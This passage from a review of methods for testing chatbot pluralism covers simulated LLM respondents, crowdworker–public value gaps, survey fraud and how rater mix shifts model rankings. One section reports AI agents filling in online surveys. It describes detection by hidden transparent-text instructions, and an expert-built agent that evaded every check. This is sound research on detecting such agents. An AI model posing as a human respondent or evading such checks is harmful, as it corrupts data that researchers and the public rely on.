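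More personal data helps somewhat. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o instructions based on how particular people had written to chatbots, including their typos and filler words. A second copy of GPT-4o judged whether simulated and real conversations matched on five aspects, such as style and pacing. The instructions raised the match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. The simulated users wrote more like real people, but this provides little evidence about what they would prefer.

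A person's own answers are much more informative. Ahn and colleagues examined stable differences between people on specific questions, apart from each person's general tendency to answer high or low. An earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of this variation, while the simulation captured about 10%. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives the model examples of an evaluator's past choices and reasons, but this requires researchers to collect real judgments from everyone they want to simulate.

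### Too few kinds of people

The evidence mostly suggests that simulations are unrealistic for populations as well as for individuals. A realistic population would have the right range of views in the right combinations, but in three of Ahn and colleagues' four datasets, the standard deviation of simulated answers was typically only 49% to 63% of that of human answers. On the fourth, a set of political questions, GPT-3 matched the human spread almost exactly.

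Simulated respondents also misrepresent how opinions are linked. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, on 52 questions about attitudes. Attitudes predicted one another much better among simulated respondents than among real Americans, and demographic traits accounted for more of those links. The models exaggerated the main dimension of disagreement and missed secondary ones. For example, devout churchgoers who support abortion rights would probably be too rare among simulated respondents. A chatbot that serves two opposing camps well could therefore pass a test on these respondents but fail the many real people who fit neither camp.

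*The Persona Fidelity Gap* reports a similar problem with consumer tastes. It compares simulated shoppers with about 268,000 Amazon reviewers by measuring coverage, the share of real people who have at least one simulated person close to them. The threshold for "close" depends on how far away each real person's nearest real neighbours are. Even when each simulated shopper started from a real customer's history, coverage was only 4.6% to 9.4%. The same simulations ranked individual items with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

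Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call this narrowing persona collapse. They gave eight models 1,144 profiles with 26 attributes each and had the models complete a personality questionnaire. Coverage of a sample of 2,058 Americans ranged from 6% to 80%. Adding more profiles barely helped. The profiles were a deliberately varied stress test, not a sample of Americans, so the percentages don't measure how well a matched set of profiles would do. Xiao and colleagues did not test any general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

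Models that followed their profiles closely had a different fault, which was that they exaggerated the differences between groups. Each profile assigned a low, neutral or high level of traits such as extraversion. In all of these models, the high and low groups differed by more than 6 standard deviations, and in one by 13.7. Xiao and colleagues compare this with ordinary differences between human groups, which are usually below 0.5. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the profiles sort people by the trait itself, but even the top and bottom thirds of a normally distributed trait differ by only about 4 within-group standard deviations.

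The distortion also varies by task. One model gave the neutral answer to 84% of personality items but used the full range of answers on moral questions. In all eight models, the profile's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral answers, whereas Barrie and Cerina found that demographics explained too much. A correction that works for one model and questionnaire may therefore fail on another. Longer descriptions don't reliably help either, since *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that richer profiles reduced the diversity of simulated people.

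Many studies don't specify which population their simulated people represent, which makes such errors hard to detect. In *Whose Personae?* (AIES 2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 papers from leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population", and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative.

### Ensembles fitted to survey data

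The best case for simulation gives up the idea that each simulated respondent stands for a particular kind of person. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, treat simulated respondents as ingredients to mix until the total matches a real survey. They first generate up to 300 varied profiles, adding more wherever the answers are too uniform. All the simulated respondents then answer the survey. For answer k to question i, the predicted share of the population is

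p_ik = w_1·d_1,ik + … + w_J·d_J,ik,

where d_j,ik is 1 if simulated respondent j chose that answer and 0 if not, and w_j is the respondent's weight. A regression chooses the weights that bring these shares closest to the real ones, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Wang and colleagues fit the weights on 85% of a survey's questions and test them on the rest.

They tried this on 14 surveys from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The average squared error on the test questions was 0.014, compared with 0.029 when they drew the respondents from PERSONA's census-based profiles and weighted them the same way. The square roots of these figures give a typical error in an answer's share of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 17 for PERSONA's profiles. On one survey about science, a plain average of the simulated respondents had nearly four times the squared error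 of the weighted average. Each survey cost about 80 cents to simulate.

An error of 12 points is still large. It is about twice the average that Pew found in opt-in samples of real people, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because squaring gives large misses more weight. The method also works less well for distinctive populations. When Wang and colleagues fitted American-style profiles to survey answers from Hong Kong, the fitted profiles did better on average than profiles written for Hong Kong, but they did worse more often on the questions where the two societies differ most. Accurate answers to those questions matter most for a test of pluralism.

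Fitted ensembles also depend on human data. They can estimate answers to new questions on a topic that a good survey already covers, or to questions that an earlier round of a survey left out. Researchers cannot fit the weights for a group that no survey has reached. The method also predicts answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not reveal which chatbot reply the same people would prefer.

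### Uses that the evidence supports

Simulated respondents are well suited to piloting because they can expose confusing instructions, broken software and errors in the analysis before anyone pays human participants. They can also suggest prompts, but researchers shouldn't discard a prompt because simulated respondents agree about it, since they agree too often. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, compared simulations with 996 Americans and likewise recommended simulation for exploratory work but not for measurement. Prolific has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the independent studies also support it.

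A second reasonable use is ranking models coarsely. If the options are shown in random order, a simulation will probably detect when one chatbot is much worse than another for most people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many systems in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and level of difficulty, and reporting whether the ranking holds. When two models are as close as the two tuned ones in PRISM-X, only the human comparison can show which is better.

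Claims about pluralism depend on what particular groups prefer, how often people disagree and whether a reply suits the person who asked for it. Language models that simulate respondents are unreliable on all three. A company could use them to choose which three of its twenty candidate chatbots to test in India, but it would need the judgments of Indian adults to claim that the winner reflects their views.

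## How the values of crowdworkers differ from those of the public

Researchers who want judgments from real people usually recruit them through an online platform, which can supply hundreds of raters within a day. Early work on tuning language models with human feedback used few raters, nearly all of them crowdworkers. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviews 50 papers that used human feedback to steer language models, most of which had fewer than 100 raters. In a dataset from Anthropic, 20 people gave 80% of the feedback, and in one from OpenAI, five people gave half. The raters were overwhelmingly English speakers in the United States, aged 25 to 34, with master's degrees. Only nine of the 50 papers documented their raters well.

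If 20 people provide 80% of the data, each provides 4% on average. For estimating what people in general prefer, such a dataset is no more informative than one from about 31 equally active raters (1 / (20 × 0.04²)), no matter how many people provided the rest.

Newer datasets, such as PRISM and the five-country survey of 15,000 people, have far more raters. But recruiting more people from the same pool only reduces chance error. If the values of a platform's workers differ from the public's, a sample of 10,000 workers will differ about as much as a sample of 100. Researchers therefore need to know how large the difference is and whether they can remove it by adjusting for traits such as age and education.

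### The same questions on two panels

The closest direct test comes from the Sentience Institute, which surveys Americans about the moral status and risks of AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two samples of American adults who answered the same questions in late 2024. The polling company Ipsos and several partner panels supplied 1,099 people, and Prolific supplied 1,510 through its "Representative Sample" option, which fills quotas for traits such as age, sex and ethnicity.

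Even after the researchers weighted the Ipsos and Prolific samples to census figures, answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. With samples of this size, a gap of about 4 percentage points on an evenly split question is statistically significant, so the 82% figure doesn't show how large the differences were. Some gaps were larger. A ban on developing sentient AI had the support of 66% of the Ipsos sample and 57% of the Prolific sample. Prolific respondents also expressed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it.

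The Prolific and Ipsos samples differed in ways that the Prolific quotas did not cover. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative), Prolific respondents averaged 2.83 and Ipsos respondents 3.14. Among Prolific respondents, 64% had had a conversation with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of Ipsos respondents. Only 0.7% of the Prolific sample had not finished high school, compared with 10.4% of the Ipsos sample. The Prolific sample was also less religious, with 36% non-religious compared with 22% of the Ipsos sample. The Ipsos figure seems to exclude atheists, who were too few to appear in the published breakdown, so the true gap may be a few points smaller.

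It would be natural to blame the different answers on these differences in background. Pauketat and colleagues tested that with an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a method that economists often use to study wage gaps. It splits the gap between two groups' averages into two parts:

gap = Σ b_k · (difference between the groups in trait k) + remainder.

Here b_k is the effect of trait k on the answer, which the researchers estimate by regression within each group and then average. The sum is the part of the difference between the groups' answers that their different make-up explains, and the remainder is what would be left if their make-up were the same.

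Suppose two samples rate a spiritual reply to the loss prompt, with averages of 6 and 5 out of 10. In the first sample 80% of people are religious, in the second 60%, and being religious raises a person's rating by 2 points in both. The difference in religion then explains 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, or 40% of the gap. The other 60% arises because both religious and non-religious people in the first sample gave higher ratings than their counterparts in the second.

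Ipsos respondents averaged 2.94 on moral concern about AI, and Prolific respondents averaged 2.51. The traits in the model explained only 4.3% of this 0.43-point gap, so giving the samples the same make-up would have closed it by about 0.02 points. On some other measures, adjustment would have widened the gap. Ipsos respondents scored 5.0 points higher on attributing a mind to AI, but the explained share was −44%, so people with equal traits would have differed by about 7.2 points. People with more exposure to AI tend to see more of a mind in it, and Prolific respondents had more exposure, so their make-up alone should have put them ahead.

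The 4.3% is a net figure, in which other traits offset the −9.1% that exposure to AI contributed to the gap in moral concern. Background can therefore still affect these attitudes even though the total is small, but correcting for the measured traits would not make the Prolific answers match the Ipsos ones. Pauketat and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from unmeasured traits, or from combinations of traits that a simple model does not capture.

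Ipsos is also an imperfect benchmark. Its sample came from commercial online panels too, although it matched the census on education, income and region as well as on age, sex and ethnicity. The comparison therefore shows that two reputable suppliers of "representative" Americans disagree, but not that Prolific is always the one in error. The Ipsos answers call for a little caution because 17% of that sample believed that sentient AI already exists, against 11% on Prolific. The general public may really believe this more often, or more of the Ipsos respondents may have been agreeing without reading.

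### Mechanical Turk and national samples

Studies have compared crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, with better benchmarks. The platform supplied raters for at least eleven of the papers in Kirk and colleagues' review, including the Anthropic paper. In June 2013, Levay, Freese and Druckman asked about 2,000 American workers on the platform questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. *The Demographic and Political Composition of Mechanical Turk Samples* compares the workers' answers with those of 3,860 members of a randomly recruited panel who had taken the 2012 survey online.

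The crowdworkers were 16 years younger on average than the national sample, and 58% called themselves liberal to some degree, compared with 28% of the national sample. More than 40% were atheists or agnostics, compared with 10%, and 29% attended religious services, compared with 55%. Their support for the death penalty was 20 points lower, and their support for adoption by gay and lesbian couples was 21 points higher.

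A gap in religion this wide could easily change what "most people" want from a chatbot. Suppose that 20% of atheists and agnostics and 70% of everyone else prefer the spiritual reply to the loss prompt. That reply would get 65% of the vote in a sample that is 10% atheist or agnostic, but would tie at 50% in a sample that is 40% atheist or agnostic.

Levay and colleagues were more optimistic about adjustment than Pauketat and colleagues. They compared workers with national respondents, controlling for age, sex, ethnicity, income, education, marital history, religious disbelief, ideology and party. These controls shrank the gap by 86% on gay adoption, by 75% on public or private health insurance, and from 20 points to 9 on the death penalty. Workers still differed significantly on 25 of 39 political items, but usually not by much. The researchers concluded that workers do not seem to differ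 from the public in a fundamental, unmeasurable way.

The two findings are easier to reconcile given what each team was predicting. Levay and colleagues used ideology and party to predict opinions on issues that divide the parties, so it is unsurprising that these controls explained most of the difference. Opinion on the moral status of AI follows party lines much less closely, and in the Sentience Institute data politics accounted for just 1.7% of the gap in moral concern. Preferences between chatbot replies probably involve both kinds of question. Politics may explain much of the difference between crowdworkers and the public on a prompt about immigration, but less on one about how frankly to answer a grieving user. Weighting by ideology or religious disbelief is also difficult in practice because it requires reliable population figures, and the US census collects data on neither.

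Even in the more optimistic study, some differences remain after controlling for demographics. Mechanical Turk workers were 0.28 points less satisfied with their lives on a five-point scale, and the controls widened the gap to 0.35. USC Schaeffer Center's *Are MTurk Participants as Happy as the Rest of Us?* reports a survey in which participants rated their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. The average was 5.3 for 933 workers, 6.9 for 221 members of a national internet panel and 7.1 for about 137,000 people in Gallup's telephone poll. Demographics did not explain the difference. When the researchers reanalysed another team's data, the workers again averaged 5.3, while two comparison samples averaged 6.8.

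The workers' shortfall was nearly twice as large as the one for disability in the Gallup data, where people who reported a disability placed themselves 0.93 steps lower than others. The researchers suggest that workers may regard surveys as part of their working day, and being at work tends to go with lower mood. If so, some of the gap reflects how workers felt while answering rather than a lasting difference from the public. Either way, the gap is a reason for care when crowdworkers judge replies about grief, loneliness or emotional wellbeing.

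Crowdworkers also spend their time differently from the public. *The daily lives of crowdsourced U.S. respondents* (Rinderknecht, Doan and Sayer, 2025) compared time diaries from 136 people on Mechanical Turk and 156 on Prolific with 468 diaries from the American Time Use Survey. The online respondents spent more time alone and at home, and less on housework and caring for others, even after adjustment for demographics. The samples are small, but raters who do less caring than other people of their age and sex may be poor judges of how a chatbot should advise an exhausted parent.

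Online pools also differ from one another. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023) compared five sources of respondents. Those from Mechanical Turk and Prolific scored higher on neuroticism and lower on conscientiousness than those from CloudResearch and Qualtrics. Mechanical Turk respondents were also the most likely to believe conspiracy theories. "Crowdworkers" is therefore too broad a label for a dataset's documentation, which needs at least the platform's name and the date.

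All of these comparisons measure opinions, religion, mood, personality or habits, which are related to values, but none uses a standard inventory of values. Such inventories include Schwartz's scale of basic values, the moral foundations questionnaire and the questions of the World Values Survey. The gap in religion suggests that crowdworkers would lean towards the secular end of the traditional–secular dimension that the five-country survey used. The figures on religion and ideology are not enough to determine how far they would lean, or where they would fall between economic security and self-expression.

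### Accuracy against official figures

Researchers can check survey answers about facts, such as whether people smoke or receive food stamps, against government figures, but they can check answers about attitudes only against other surveys. A 2023 Pew Research Center study used government figures to compare the accuracy of three opt-in samples and three randomly recruited panels, each with about 5,000 people surveyed in mid-2021. The opt-in samples had average errors of 5.0 to 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 to 3.0 for the random panels, so the gap was not due to one unusually bad supplier.

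Opt-in samples had much larger errors for some groups. On the 25 benchmarks that Pew could break down by group, they were off by 6.4 points for all adults, 11.2 for people under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults. The random panels were off by 3.6 points for both the under-30s and Hispanic adults. A supplier could therefore be accurate enough for claims about Americans overall but inadequate for claims about young or Hispanic Americans.

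Pew Research Center's *Assessing the accuracy of online nonprobability surveys* (2016) used one questionnaire to compare nine opt-in samples with Pew's own randomly recruited panel. Average errors in the opt-in samples ranged from 5.8 to 10.1 points, and Pew's panel ranked fifth of the ten for accuracy. It was the most accurate on topics other than civic and political life but tied for the worst on those, probably because Pew had recruited its members at the end of a 20-minute telephone survey about politics. People who agree to that are unusually civic-minded. Random recruitment doesn't prevent a survey from overrepresenting people who like surveys. Pew later recruited by post and adjusted for volunteering, but in 2021 all three randomly recruited panels overestimated turnout at the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while the opt-in samples came within 3.

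The 2016 data also show that demographic quotas don't guarantee an accurate sample. According to Pew Research Center's *Demographic, political and interest profiles*, the two least accurate samples ranked second and third for how well they matched the population on sex, age, race, ethnicity and education before weighting. The most accurate sample matched the population well, but its supplier had also balanced it on traits such as party, ideology and political interest. A survey can't measure the share of liberals in the population if the supplier has already fixed their share of the sample.

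A survey sample's accuracy on official benchmarks is only indirect evidence of how well it measures values. Pew Research Center cautions that political attitudes are only weakly related to many of the benchmarks, so an average error of 8 points on the benchmarks need not mean an error of 8 points on questions about immigration. On one attitude question, an average of 54% of the opt-in respondents wanted government to do more to solve problems, compared with 48% of Pew's panel, but there is no official figure to show which was closer to the public's view.

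On the same question, the choice of sample can change how far apart the parties appear. In the most accurate opt-in sample, 76% of Democrats wanted government to do more and 82% of Republicans thought it was already doing too much. In one of the two least accurate, the figures were 68% and 66%. If everyone chose one of the two answers, the parties were 58 points apart in the first sample and 34 in the second. A Pew telephone survey put them about 43 points apart. A model that matched each party's answers in one of these samples would match them poorly in another, even though all the samples correctly show that Democrats and Republicans disagree.

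### Careless answers

A representative sample can still include many people who don't read the questions. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* compares nine sources with 13,053 respondents in total. Sources that used demographic quotas tended to be more representative, both on the traits in the quotas and on attitudes, but their respondents often did worse on measures that included attention, effort, honesty and speed. Prolific and Ipsos may show the same trade-off, but the Sentience Institute's comparison was not designed to measure it.

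People who build tests of pluralism therefore risk getting either attentive raters who think too much alike or careless ones whose random clicks look like disagreement. Random clicks distort estimates of small minorities the most. If one respondent in ten clicks at random between two replies, a true split of 60–40 becomes 59–41, but a true split of 95–5 becomes 90.5–9.5, which makes the minority view look almost twice as common. A developer who uses a threshold of, say, 8% to decide which views belong in the Overton window would then wrongly include that view.

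In the nine-source comparison, two attention checks near the start of a survey improved the quality of the answers without making the samples less representative. An attention check is a question with an obvious right answer, such as an instruction to select "strongly disagree". Repeating some questions also helps, because it shows how consistently people answer. In the five-platform study, people's opinions on green energy investment matched their own later answers much less closely on Mechanical Turk than on the other platforms.

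Some careless respondents say yes to most questions instead of answering at random. Pew Research Center asked everyone in the 2021 samples 16 yes-or-no questions and counted those who said yes to at least ten. They made up 8% of all adults, 15% of people under 30 and 19% of Hispanic adults in the opt-in samples, but only 1% or 2% of each group in the random panels. Pew calls them "bogus respondents" and attributes much of the opt-in error to them. They may say yes in the hope of qualifying for more paid questions. If 8% of the Ipsos sample had agreed with everything, and nobody on Prolific had, support for banning sentient AI among the remaining Ipsos respondents would have been 63% instead of 66%, which would account for a third of the gap between the two samples.

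### Fraud and false identities

Respondents who say yes to anything will also say they belong to a group, which can badly distort results for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of a sample and 2% of everyone else falsely claims membership, about two-thirds of its supposed members don't belong to it. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) describes a real case that looks similar. When the Orthodox Studies Institute surveyed Orthodox Christians through an opt-in source, it did not believe the results, in which more than a quarter of those who identified as Macedonian Orthodox were Black or Hispanic.

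Langer, who runs a survey research company, also describes a better-known failure involving two YouGov surveys for the Bible Society, which had suggested that young people in Britain were returning to church. YouGov later acknowledged that it had not properly applied some of its anti-fraud measures, and that fraudulent respondents were unusually common in the demographic groups on which the survey focused. It estimated that they shifted the main result by a few points. The Bible Society had no access to the checks and relied on YouGov's assurances, which is much the same position an AI developer is in when it buys ratings from a panel.

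Some survey fraud involves no genuine respondents. American prosecutors have charged eight people with conspiring to sell $10 million of fraudulent survey data. Senior staff at the survey company Op4G allegedly had recruits known as "ants" pose as genuine participants between 2014 and 2024. At least three defendants have pleaded guilty.

More commonly, a real person lies about where they live. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026) describes how Leib Litman and colleagues studied Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of poor data. They showed the account holders pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English. The account holders claimed to be American, but 96% chose the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. In video interviews, many turned out to live abroad and speak little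 English, and the researchers found Facebook posts offering worker accounts for sale. Litman co-founded CloudResearch, which sells cleaner samples, but the results of the picture test are hard to explain otherwise.

Crowdworkers who give false locations blur the differences between countries that a test might be meant to measure. In the five-country survey, 61% of Americans and 35% of Indians chose the default reply. If a tenth of an American sample were really in India and answered as other Indians did, the American figure would drop to about 58%. The distortion would probably be worse in practice, since someone rushing through a survey in a second language doesn't reliably report Indian preferences either.

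### Answers written by AI

Language models have added another way to fake an answer. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people surveyed in person and on several AI agents, which are programs that can fill in a web survey unaided. Five of the tests caught agents and rarely flagged people. One looks for typing that is too fast or too regular, and another hides an instruction in transparent text that software can read but people can't see.

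The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms and counted everyone who failed at least one of the five tests. The failure rate was 2.4% among the people they met in person, 6% on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, 19.6% on Qualtrics and 41% on Mechanical Turk. With only 76 to 205 people per platform, the ranking in the middle is uncertain, but Mechanical Turk clearly had the highest failure rate. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for it at the end of July 2026, so its problems now matter mostly to people assessing existing datasets.

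*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) gives much lower figures. Among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, AI agents made up 11% to 16% of the Mechanical Turk samples and 1% or less of every other sample. Even the Mechanical Turk cases looked more like traditional bots than language models. The lead author works for Prolific, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes, so the company has an interest in the result. But in a trial, its detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people.

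Much of the disagreement is about what to count. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a person who asks a chatbot for help, an agent that completes a survey when somebody gives it the link, and an agent that maintains a platform account without human involvement. Two of its authors have worked for or advised Prolific. The Prolific-led study counted agents, while some of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used can also flag a person who looks up an answer or pastes in text. The two sets of figures can therefore both be roughly right if autonomous agents are rare on the better platforms and people who rely on a chatbot are much more common.

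How often crowdworkers use language models depends on the task. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though some of them may not have used a chatbot. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) puts reported use of language models at nearly a third in text-heavy crowd work. The Prolific-led study also found that participants used such help mainly on open-ended or difficult questions. Tests that ask raters to write an ideal reply, or to explain their values in their own words, are therefore more exposed to language model use than tests that ask them to pick one of four replies.

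Better agents can escape detection. Zhang and colleagues had an expert build one with full knowledge of their tests, and they never caught it. The agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, and it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people. Fraud of this quality currently loses money, but that would change if agents became cheap enough to run.

For anyone measuring values, the damage depends on how AI-written answers differ from human ones. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person, which looks like a striking difference in values. Once the researchers removed the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and about three-quarters of the difference vanished. The question is an extreme case, as it asks the cheats about cheating. But it does show that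 some of what passes for crowdworkers' distinctive values can be contamination. (Language models can't explain the religious and political gaps of 2013.)

*Synthetic respondents and the illusion of human data* argues that even a modest share of AI-written answers can compress the extremes of opinion in survey data. That would fit the evidence that language models give too narrow a range of answers when they play human respondents. If so, AI-written answers hide real disagreement while random clicks add false disagreement, and the two effects may not cancel out.

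### Sizes of the measured differences

The figures below give the online sample first and the comparison sample second. Both samples are weighted only in the figures for the ban on sentient AI and in the Pew row, where Pew weighted all the samples.

| Trait | Online sample | Direction | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls self liberal | Mechanical Turk, 2013 | Higher | 58% v 28% | Levay and colleagues |
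| Political position, 1 (very liberal) to 5 | Prolific, 2024 | More liberal | 2.83 v 3.14 | Pauketat and colleagues |
| Wants government to do more | Nine opt-in samples, 2016 | Higher | 54% v 48% | Pew Research Center |
| Atheist or agnostic | Mechanical Turk, 2013 | Higher | Over 40% v 10% | Levay and colleagues |
| Non-religious | Prolific, 2024 | Higher | 36% v 22% | Pauketat and colleagues |
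| Attends religious services | Mechanical Turk, 2013 | Lower | 29% v 55% | Levay and colleagues |
| Supports the death penalty | Mechanical Turk, 2013 | Lower | 54% v 75% | Levay and colleagues |
| Supports a ban on sentient AI | Prolific, 2024 | Lower | 57% v 66% | Pauketat and colleagues |
| Has conversed with an AI or robot | Prolific, 2024 | Higher | 64% v 29% | Pauketat and colleagues |
| Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | Mechanical Turk, published 2019 | Lower | 5.3 v 6.9 and 7.1 | USC Schaeffer Center |

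## Whether the choice of raters changes the verdict on a model

Differences between crowdworkers and the public matter to a test only if they change its conclusion. Suppose a developer is choosing between two chatbots, X and Y. Group A prefers X by 60 to 40, and group B prefers Y by 60 to 40. If group A makes up 60% of the raters and group B the rest, X wins with 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52% of the vote. If group A makes up 40%, X loses with 48%, even though each group's preferences are the same.

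More generally, let s be group A's share of the raters, and let a and b be the shares of groups A and B that prefer X. Then

X's vote = s·a + (1 − s)·b,

and an error in s moves X's vote by the size of the error times (a − b). In the example, 20 points of error times a 20-point difference between the groups moves the vote by 4 points. The winner changes only if the shift carries the vote across 50%. If both groups prefer the same model, no mix of them can change the winner, although it can change the margin.

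This makes it possible to check how fragile a result is. Atheists and agnostics were overrepresented by about 30 percentage points among Mechanical Turk workers in 2013. If a chatbot won 60% of the vote in that pool, correcting the mix would overturn the result only if its vote share was at least 33 points higher among atheists and agnostics than among everyone else. For a chatbot that won 52%, a difference of 7 points would be enough.

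The formula assumes that raters from each group vote as the rest of their group would. If they don't, a ranking can be wrong even when the group shares are right. Suppose groups A and B each make up half of both the pool and the public, and 40% of B prefers X in both. If 66% of A prefers X in the pool but only 56% does among the public, X gets 53% of the votes in the test but would get 48% from the public. The comparison of Prolific and Ipsos suggests that such differences within groups are common, at least for attitudes to AI.

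### When a few people choose for everyone

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how much the choice of raters matters to the people who are given the model those raters prefer. They used ratings of 21 language models, collected in late 2023 from PRISM's participants, who were all recruited through Prolific. In each trial, they drew a small panel at random, picked the model with the panel's highest average rating, and imposed it on everyone. They then measured how highly other people had rated that model and how often those people had chosen it over the alternatives.

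The researchers compared seven kinds of panel. Four were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample matched to the census. The other three were 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over. In the American data, smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people in general rated poorly. Panels of 100 men also picked models that were worse for the population as a whole than those picked by mixed panels of 100.

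The all-white panels appeared to do slightly better than mixed panels for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white. A developer who checked only the average would have concluded that the all-white panels were better.

When people in the American sample compared four models, they chose the most popular one only 45% of the time, so they usually preferred another model. A better panel of raters can identify the most popular model, but that model still won't suit everyone.

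Kirk and colleagues also found that rankings varied by region. One small model from Meta ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and one from Mistral ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. These differences are hard to interpret, because people chose their own topics and the models did better on some topics than others. Chance also plays a large part. When the researchers drew 100 people at random, the top ten models were roughly tied. The models are long out of date, so the study is now useful mainly for its method.

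### Rankings by age, politics and language

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) made a much larger comparison, called HUMAINE. They had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two anonymous chatbots at once, on any topic, and then pick the better one or declare a tie. The study covered 28 chatbots and filled quotas for 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each group liked each chatbot, then weighted the groups by their shares of the population.

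Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age divided the raters most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. If only Americans aged 18 to 34 had been recruited, the winner would have been Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, which came fifth among Americans aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

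Online pools are often young enough for this to matter. According to *Online panels in social science research* (Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019), 70% of Mechanical Turk workers were under 40, compared with 35% of Americans. Suppose 55% of people under 40 prefer X to Y, but only 45% of older people do. That 10-point difference is enough to reverse the result, because X would get 52% of the vote on Mechanical Turk but only 48.5% among the public.

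HUMAINE's ranks exaggerate small differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a model could move three places with little change in how much people liked it. The conversations were also mostly mundane. About 72% were requests for information, and when Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the answers were ties. Political groups might disagree more about replies on immigration or abortion than they did here.

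All three authors work for Prolific, which sells the kind of sampling that the paper recommends, but independent evidence supports the general point. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed votes from LMArena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models, and grouped them by the language of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model on the pooled votes but left a significant gap for some languages. Choosing at random among four models, with suitable probabilities, gave a better result for the worst-served language group.

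With three or more models, a small change in the mix of raters can swap two of them or leave no overall winner at all. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers prefer model 1 to both of the others, and model 2 to model 3, each time by 80 to 20. Spanish speakers also prefer 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 by 80 to 20, but they prefer 3 to 1 by the same margin. If 55% of raters are English speakers, model 1 beats model 3 with 53% of the vote and wins overall. If only 45% are, model 1 gets 47% against model 3 and loses. Each model then beats one rival and loses to the other, so there is no overall winner, though a leaderboard that gives every model a single score would still rank one of them first.

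Some people who run or design leaderboards have begun to acknowledge the problem. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing models, warns that the site's rankings depend on who uses it and what they ask, and calls the positions "indicative rather than definitive". *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the top k models as a set, so that no large group of users would prefer a model outside the set to those in it. The largest group that can be left dissatisfied shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. This protects sizeable minorities of voters, but not people who never vote.

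### Large differences that leave the ranking alone

AI models can match some groups' views much better than others' even when the same model matches each group best. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten models' answers with those of 50,116 European Social Survey respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model 47 of the survey's questions about values and opinions, repeating each question 20 times and using the model's most common answer. The main analysis left out questions that at least one model refused to answer every time.

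A person's alignment score with a model is the average, over all questions, of

1 − (distance between the two answers) / (number of possible answers).

If a person answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, their agreement on that question is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Averaged over the ten models, agreement was 0.09 higher for Swedes than for Bulgarians, the largest gap between any two countries. It was about 0.05 higher for Protestants than for Muslims, and about 0.01 higher for women than for men. Depending on the model, country alone explained 7.3% to 27.8% of the variation in people's scores, about as much as 15 social and demographic traits explained together, or more.

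Giving every country the same demographic mix barely reduced the differences between countries. So weighting a Swedish sample to match Bulgaria's ages, incomes and religions would probably not reproduce the verdict of Bulgarian raters.

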